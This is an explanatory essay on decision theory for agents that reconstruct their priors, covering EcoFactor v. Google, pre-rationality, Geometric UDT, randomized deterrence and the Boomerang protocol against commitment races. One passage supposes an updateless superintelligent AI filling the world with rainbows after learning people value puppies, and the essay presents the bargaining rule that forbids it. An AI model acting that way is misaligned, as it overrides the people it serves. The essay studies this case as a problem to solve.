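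In May 2025, the full Federal Circuit decided *EcoFactor v. Google*, which concerned the evidence for the imaginary price. EcoFactor had a patent on smart thermostats, and a jury awarded it about $20 million for infringement by Google's Nest products. EcoFactor's damages expert relied on three licences that other companies had bought for lump sums. Each contained a statement that EcoFactor believed the sum reflected a particular royalty per unit. The expert told the jury that the companies had agreed to that rate.

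The court held that the licences didn't support this. They recorded what EcoFactor believed, and two of them included a statement that the payment did not reflect a royalty. The court ordered a new trial on damages because the judge should have kept that testimony from the jury.

Such a sentence could raise the damages in a later case. Suppose a company pays $1 million for a patent licence and sells ten million units, which works out to 10 cents a unit. If the licence also says that the patent owner believes the rate is $1 a unit, the company may not care, since it pays $1 million either way. In a later case against a company that sold 20 million units, a rate of 10 cents would give damages of $2 million, while a rate of $1 would give $20 million. EcoFactor may or may not have had future trials in mind, but a patent owner who expects them has a reason to put the higher figure in every licence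 it signs.

An agent that checks its reconstructed prior against old documents can be tricked in the same way. A counterparty can write its own estimate into their correspondence years before the estimate matters, when neither has any reason to argue. The agent may later find the estimate, see that it never objected, and conclude that it used to agree. Google could bring its own expert, cross-examine EcoFactor's and appeal, but an agent reconstructing its prior alone would have to think of the objections itself.

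## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

An agent can build some checks into its own procedure, though each of them costs it something.

### Settling the rules in advance

The most direct way to prevent a flattering prior is to fix time 0, and the method for setting priors, before anyone knows which answers would be convenient. An agent might write down that it will always use the odds it would have given on the evening before a flip. The agent that learned on Tuesday that its coin was bent would then have to use 38 percent whether the coin landed heads or tails, even when Monday's odds suited it better.

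A late adopter can do this properly only for coins that nobody has flipped yet, because it would already know the results when writing a rule for its old coins.

An agent that decides in advance to treat every coin as fair can also lose money. Suppose a reliable predictor will give the agent $150 on heads if it predicts that the agent would pay $100 on tails. Being willing to pay gains $25 on average if the coin is fair, but loses $25 on average if it lands heads only 30 percent of the time. An agent that always finds an excuse to refuse gets nothing in either case. If every coin is one of these two kinds, the rule does better than always refusing only when more than half of them are fair.

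A hasty commitment can leave an agent worse off even when its probabilities are correct. Suppose Carla and Bob must divide $10. Carla is afraid of conflict, so she binds herself to accept any offer above 20 percent, and Bob, who knows this, offers her $2.01. She later learns of a policy she would have preferred, which accepts low offers just rarely enough that Bob would do better by offering $5. If her commitment is closed-minded, she must keep accepting $2.01, even though people usually recommend closed-mindedness as a protection against exploitation.

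An agent may lock in an assumption without noticing that it has made one. Suppose it commits itself to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself at time 0 would have wanted. It defines "maximally wise" as having the list of possibilities, principles for setting priors and view of what exists that it has now. If it later rejects parts of Bayesianism and stops thinking in terms of priors, it will still be bound to look for the policy that is best according to a prior, because it wrote the definition in the only terms it had at the time.

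### Rules for changing the rules

A proposal called "really open-minded updatelessness" would release this agent from its plan, because it lets agents revise their plans in response to any refinement that a maximally wise version of themselves would endorse. The refinement could be a new possibility, a better principle for setting priors or a reason to stop using priors.

Nobody has worked out a full specification. It would have to distinguish progress in reflection from manipulation and from arbitrary drift, which is hard to do. Ideal reflection might require full information, but a real agent hears only some arguments, in a particular order. A counterparty could therefore use only sound arguments and still choose which conclusion the agent reaches. In the case of the singer in Bob's shower, someone who wants to protect the landlord can give you a reason to count people that holds up when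 you examine it, and not mention an equally good reason to count roles.

This rule protects an agent from its own early mistakes better than ordinary open-mindedness does, but it gives a counterparty more ways to manipulate the agent. A predictor can influence an open-minded Alice only by making her think of a new kind of driver, but it could also influence a really open-minded Alice by changing her standards for good reasoning. She may also have to settle for an unfinished version of the rule, because other agents could commit themselves while she is still refining it.

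One possible safeguard is for an agent to learn everything first and only then decide which information to act on. Acting on information helps the agent respond to its situation, but it also gives anyone who controls that information some control over the agent's actions. Suppose Alice decides to act on news about crazy drivers only if the news is genuine, and to ignore it if a normal predictor arranged for her to hear it. The predictor can work out what would convince her that the news is genuine, and dare whenever it can supply that. If she ignores all such news, the predictor loses this power over her, but she is back to a fixed plan with whatever errors it contains. She therefore faces the same tradeoff between flexibility and firmness when she decides which news to act on.

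An agent can't use its prior to decide which facts its policy should respond to while it is still reconstructing that prior. It may have to rely on experience instead, for instance by noticing that discoveries in some subjects have almost never reduced anyone's bargaining power. Other agents may choose different facts.

### Asking where a prior came from

Alice could also check a prior by asking how she came to have it. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, makes this idea precise. Standard models of belief assume that everyone knows everyone's priors, which leaves no room for wondering where they came from. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier self, who doesn't yet know which priors people will end up with. This earlier self has a "pre-prior" q, which covers ordinary facts and also the processes that give people their priors, such as genes and upbringing. Hanson then requires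 that

q(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

Here E is any event, p₁ to p_N are the priors that the N agents ended up with, and pᵢ is the prior of the agent in question. So the agent's prior has to match what its earlier self would believe after learning which prior each agent had been given. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality.

It implies that if an event is just as likely when the agent gets one prior as when it gets another, both priors must give that event the same probability. Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute the disagreement to different priors. Neither can accept that, whatever the size of the universe, they were just as likely to have received each other's priors. Each has to believe that his own prior would have been different if the universe had been different, and that his colleague's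 prior follows the truth only as far as it follows his own. That is hard to believe if the difference comes from, say, a gene for optimism, because who gets that gene doesn't depend on how good the universe is. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson's later account for a general audience, gives a more alarming example, in which you learn that someone stuck a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and made random changes.

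The condition catches at least some flattering priors. Suppose the prize is $150, and the agent thinks it equally likely that its coin was fair and that it was bent to land heads 38 percent of the time. After tails, the agent declares that the coin was certainly bent, which makes paying worth −$5. After heads, it would have declared that the coin was certainly fair. Its earlier self knows about this habit, so when it hears that the agent has settled on "bent", it learns only that the coin landed tails. A bent coin does that 62 percent of the time and a fair one 50 percent, so the probability that the coin was bent rises from 50 percent to

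0.62 / (0.62 + 0.50) ≈ 55 percent.

The agent claims 100 percent but is entitled to at most 55 percent. At 55 percent, the coin had about a 43 percent chance of landing heads. That is above the break-even point of 40 percent, so the agent should pay.

This works only because the test concerns how the coin was made. If the agent applied it to how the coin landed, it would give heads a probability of zero and refuse to pay, so someone still has to decide to exclude the result from the test.

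Pre-rationality also helps against a counterparty who chooses how to describe the possibilities. Alice gave crazy drivers nearly twice the probability on a form with two boxes as on one with five. If the form was chosen for reasons unrelated to how common crazy drivers are, she should have given the same figure on both. She now knows that something is wrong, but not what the figure should be.

Wei Dai made this complaint about pre-rationality in general. In his example, a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third, and the robot finds out. The robot can keep the belief it was given without breaking any law of probability, and Hanson's condition includes no method for replacing it. Hanson replied that he was offering one constraint on rational belief, and that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting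 point was too much to ask for at once. Demski, discussing the exchange in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position but admits to having no idea how to fix it. The closest thing to a model for a fix is an agent designed to notice when a cosmic ray has altered its memory and restore the original contents. Alice could do the same if she had held an opinion before she saw the form, but a late adopter often has no earlier opinion to restore.

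Demski also wonders why a condition on pre-priors should matter to an agent that doesn't have a pre-prior. This objection seems weaker for agents that reconstruct their priors than for other agents, since a reconstructing agent already defers to a state of mind that it may never have been in.

The condition has a drawback even for honest agents. If two of them agree closely enough about how they came by their priors, they can't keep different ones, so an agent may have to give up an unusual but correct view because it can't explain why it would have been given the truth when others weren't. A bias that everyone shares is harder to detect. If every driver got the two-box form, Alice would learn nothing by comparing her figure with theirs. She also needs an accurate account of where her prior came from, and a counterparty may give her a misleading one.

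### Letting hypotheses bargain

An agent can arrive at its prior legitimately and still give too much influence to a world like the one with the lizards. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski only sketched how the hypotheses in a prior might bargain over their weights. The follow-up, *Geometric UDT*, gives a formula. The agent's fallback is the policy it would follow if it acted on its updated beliefs. For each hypothesis, the agent calculates how much another policy would gain over the fallback if that hypothesis were true. It then chooses the policy that maximizes the product of these gains, provided that the policy does no worse than the fallback under any hypothesis. This is the Nash bargaining solution with hypotheses in place of people.

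Demski's example is a superintelligent AI whose designers know that people value either rainbows or puppies and think each equally likely. The AI will find out which within seconds. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. But people care just as much about what the AI would have done in the other case as about what it actually does. Always making rainbows is therefore worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, an average of 100. Making whatever people turn out to value is worth 100 or 90, an average of 95. So an updateless AI would fill the world with rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. The bargaining rule forbids this, because always making rainbows is worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis, whose fallback is worth 90.

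A commenter thought that rainbows were the right answer, given what the example assumes people care about. Demski replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who love puppies. They disagree about whether an agent should always maximise its own best estimate of expected value, or should sometimes prefer a policy that protects it whichever hypothesis is true. Demski describes choosing the protective policy as acting on a "fair" prior in place of one's "honest" prior. This is a real concession, because an agent with a flattering prior also acts on weights it doesn't believe.

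The formula is very effective against one kind of manipulation. Suppose a stranger describes a world whose inhabitants would give a fortune to anyone with a policy of burning $100 on Earth. An ordinary updateless agent burns the money if the fortune is large enough. A bargaining agent refuses however large the fortune is, because burning the money would leave the hypothesis that it is on Earth $100 below its fallback, and a gain under another hypothesis can't make up for that.

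This safeguard does much worse against the lizards it was partly meant to deal with. They reward visitors for acting on updated beliefs, which is also what the fallback does. If the agent paid Omega, it would lose that reward under the Lizard World hypothesis and do worse there than the fallback. It therefore has to refuse, however unlikely the lizards are, as long as they are on the list of hypotheses. Under the old rule, the lizards' reward had to be big enough to outweigh their improbability.

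The result also depends on what counts as one hypothesis. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying Omega puts tails $100 below its fallback, so the agent refuses. If the coin is a detail inside a single hypothesis, paying gains that hypothesis $4,950, so the agent pays. Splitting matters even when no hypothesis has a veto. Suppose two hypotheses share 100 units of gains equally. If one is split into two versions with identical payoffs, the product of the gains becomes x²(100 − x), where x is the gain to each version. This is largest when x is about 67, which leaves 33 for the other hypothesis. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability to reduce this problem. If the probabilities are used as exponents in the product, the division returns to 50 each, but the vetoes remain.

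The worst difficulty, which Demski acknowledges, is that a single pair of exactly opposed hypotheses can block every bargain. Anything that benefits one harms the other, so if neither loses, neither gains, and the product of all the hypotheses' gains is zero however much the others gain. A very broad prior contains the opposite of every hypothesis in it. A counterparty who wants the agent to stay with its fallback would only have to persuade it to take one such opposite seriously. Demski suggests that a policy might need the support of only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, but hasn't specified how an agent would choose the coalition.

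### Making the dare unprofitable

Alice can also keep her prior and change her response so that the predictor no longer gains by daring. Macé and colleagues considered only policies that fix her move in each situation. Suppose instead that when the predictor dares and the crazy type occurs to her, she uses a random device to dare with probability d and otherwise swerve. Suppose also that the predictor has the same payoffs as she does and can foresee d but not the device's result. It loses 10d on average if it dares and 1 if it swerves, so a normal predictor swerves if d is above 10 percent, and Alice therefore sets d at 11 percent.

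She then gets 0 against a normal predictor. A crazy predictor dares anyway, so against it she loses 0.11 × 10 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.99 on average. Her policy is therefore worth −1.99p(C). This is better than always swerving if p(C) is below about 50 percent, and better than always daring if there are any crazy predictors.

| Share of crazy predictors | Always swerve | Always dare | Dare 11% of the time |
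|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 16% | −1 | −1.60 | −0.32 |
| 30% | −1 | −3.00 | −0.60 |
| 50% | −1 | −5.00 | −0.995 |
| 75% | −1 | −7.50 | −1.49 |

This safeguard prevents much of the manipulation that would otherwise work on her. A form that raises her estimate from 5 to 16 percent no longer changes what she does. A normal predictor gains nothing by making her think of crazy drivers, so between 10 and 50 percent she no longer has to choose between the ex ante optimal rule and the unexploitable one. Predictors that would have made themselves crazy because they foresaw her giving way now foresee an average loss of 1.1, so they don't do it.

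The same method works for offers of money. *Ultimatum game*, a reference page, describes a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In its example, the responder thinks $5 is fair. If she refused everything below $5, two players whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would get nothing. If she accepted everything, nobody would offer her $5. So she follows the policy Carla hadn't heard of and accepts an offer of $4 about 83 percent of the time. That offer then earns the proposer $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would have brought, and earns her $3.32.

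Randomly rejecting some unfair offers could also reduce the damage when two AI systems have committed themselves to different ideas of fairness. Suppose the responder thinks an even split of 100 units is fair, but the proposer insists on 67. If the responder accepts the remaining 33 slightly less than 75 percent of the time, the proposer can expect slightly less than 50 units on average and gains nothing by insisting. The two still fail to agree in about a quarter of cases, even if both are sincere. The responder also has to know what is fair, so a counterparty could exploit it without threats by persuading it that 40 units is a fair share.

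How well Alice's policy works depends heavily on what the predictor can foresee. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) compares a player who can learn only the probabilities in an opponent's strategy with one who can learn the actual move. In rock-paper-scissors, knowing that a robot plays each move a third of the time doesn't help, but anyone who can foresee its random numbers wins every round. A predictor that foresees the output of Alice's randomising device swerves in the 11 percent of cases where she would dare, and dares in the rest. She then loses 0.89 on average to normal predictors and 1.99 to crazy ones, and the policy never beats the better of her two definite ones. The threshold for giving way returns to 10 percent. So she needs a source of randomness that the predictor can't copy, which may be difficult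 if she is a computer program and the predictor can run her.

Alice also has to know how much the predictor would lose in a crash. If it would lose only 5 and she dares 11 percent of the time, it loses 0.55 on average by daring, which is less than it loses by swerving. So it dares, and Alice loses 1.99 on average against every driver. A predictor therefore has a reason to seem more afraid of crashing than it is. Alice could dare 25 percent of the time, which would deter any predictor that loses more than 4 in a crash. But she would then lose 3.25 on average to each crazy driver, and would do better to swerve if more than 31 percent of drivers were crazy. Her prior therefore matters more again when she knows less about the predictor's payoffs.

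Deterrence can also fail if it costs something to learn an agent's policy. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with an investor who is considering lending $100,000 to a man who will use a robot to handle the money. If the robot cooperates, they each make $20,000, and if it steals, the investor loses everything. She can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that it will cooperate. The man could build a robot that always cooperates, but he knows that once she has paid, she will lend if the probability is just over 83 percent, because the $2,000 is gone either way. So he builds a robot that cooperates with that probability. Her average profit from the loan is then almost zero, which doesn't cover the $2,000, so she doesn't look, and without looking she has no reason to lend.

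Kovařík and colleagues prove that this sort of prediction doesn't help in any game, such as Alice's, where the player being predicted can respond to the other's move. If Alice dares 11 percent of the time, the predictor is only 0.1 worse off daring her than swerving, so it won't give up more than 0.1 to learn her policy. If most drivers give way, it may just dare everyone. Alice would have to make her policy very easy to inspect, as the man might do with his robot, or dare more often so that the predictor has more reason to look. The investor does better if she can also lend on safer terms that yield less profit. The man then has to keep his robot honest about 88 percent of the time to get the full loan, and at that rate the robot can be worth checking.

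Even when everything works, Alice has to be prepared to crash. If the device tells her to dare against a predictor she now knows is crazy, she loses 10 when she could have lost only 1 by swerving, and daring does not deter that predictor. She will be tempted to try the device again. *The Commitment Races problem* mentions settings in which many other agents observe one's thoughts and act on what they find. Those agents would treat a driver who would try again as one who swerves.

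The policy has one advantage over refusing threats on principle. If every driver dared 11 percent of the time, fewer than 90 percent would swerve, so committing blindly would no longer be worthwhile. As long as fewer than half of predictors are crazy, each driver has a selfish reason to keep randomising. If more than half are crazy, each driver does better to swerve, and committing blindly becomes worthwhile again.

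### Slowing commitments down

The Boomerang protocol is a proposal to make commitment races less dangerous by delaying when commitments become binding. Agents register their commitments with a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, perhaps a minute, during which the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. The agent unseals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages agents from revealing it to put pressure on others. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if that agent's commitment becomes final first.

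Suppose Alice registers "I dare" one second into a game of Chicken, and Bob registers the same a second later because he hasn't seen hers. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves.

A further rule improves on this by letting a player withdraw on condition that the other does something in return. Suppose Alice gains 10 by winning, while Bob loses 20 by swerving because it ruins his paintwork. Halfway through the minute, Bob realises that they could both stop, and that he could publicly admit she was the braver driver and pay her 1. She would get 11 and he would lose 1. The rule lets Alice withdraw on condition that he does both. If the first commitments had been binding, he would have had the idea too late. Similarly, two AIs that had each demanded 60 percent of some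 resource could use the minute to discover that their demands were incompatible.

The protocol aims to leave only one race, at the very beginning, and whoever spends the least time thinking still has an advantage in it. The protocol could also start new races. An agent that seals its decision at once hints that it doesn't intend to withdraw, so agents might race to seal first. The proposal deals with this by making everyone wait before sealing. If agents can make last-minute offers that leave no time for a reply, those offers will need another deadline. Since its revisions, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* has had a similarly limited aim, which is to stop a small overlap between two hasty commitments from turning into a disaster.

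Agents may also find ways round the rules. Bob could dare even though he came second, to frighten Alice or to build a reputation for ruthlessness for later games. Making everyone anonymous would prevent that, but it would also destroy the reputations of agents that keep their word. Alice could announce her decision publicly and have a trusted proxy seal it for her. Nobody else could then prove its contents to cancel the commitment, but everyone who trusted the proxy would believe her. An agent that can commit by other means, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel, doesn't need to register. The system therefore needs most agents to use it and to penalise those that commit elsewhere, and agents that already have an advantage in making ruthless commitments will have little reason to join.

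The delay helps an agent that would otherwise have to reconstruct its prior later, because the agent can discover missing possibilities while it can still act on them. But a counterparty can use the delay too. If Bob tells Alice about crazy drivers forty seconds into the minute, she has only twenty seconds to work out how common they are and why he mentioned them.
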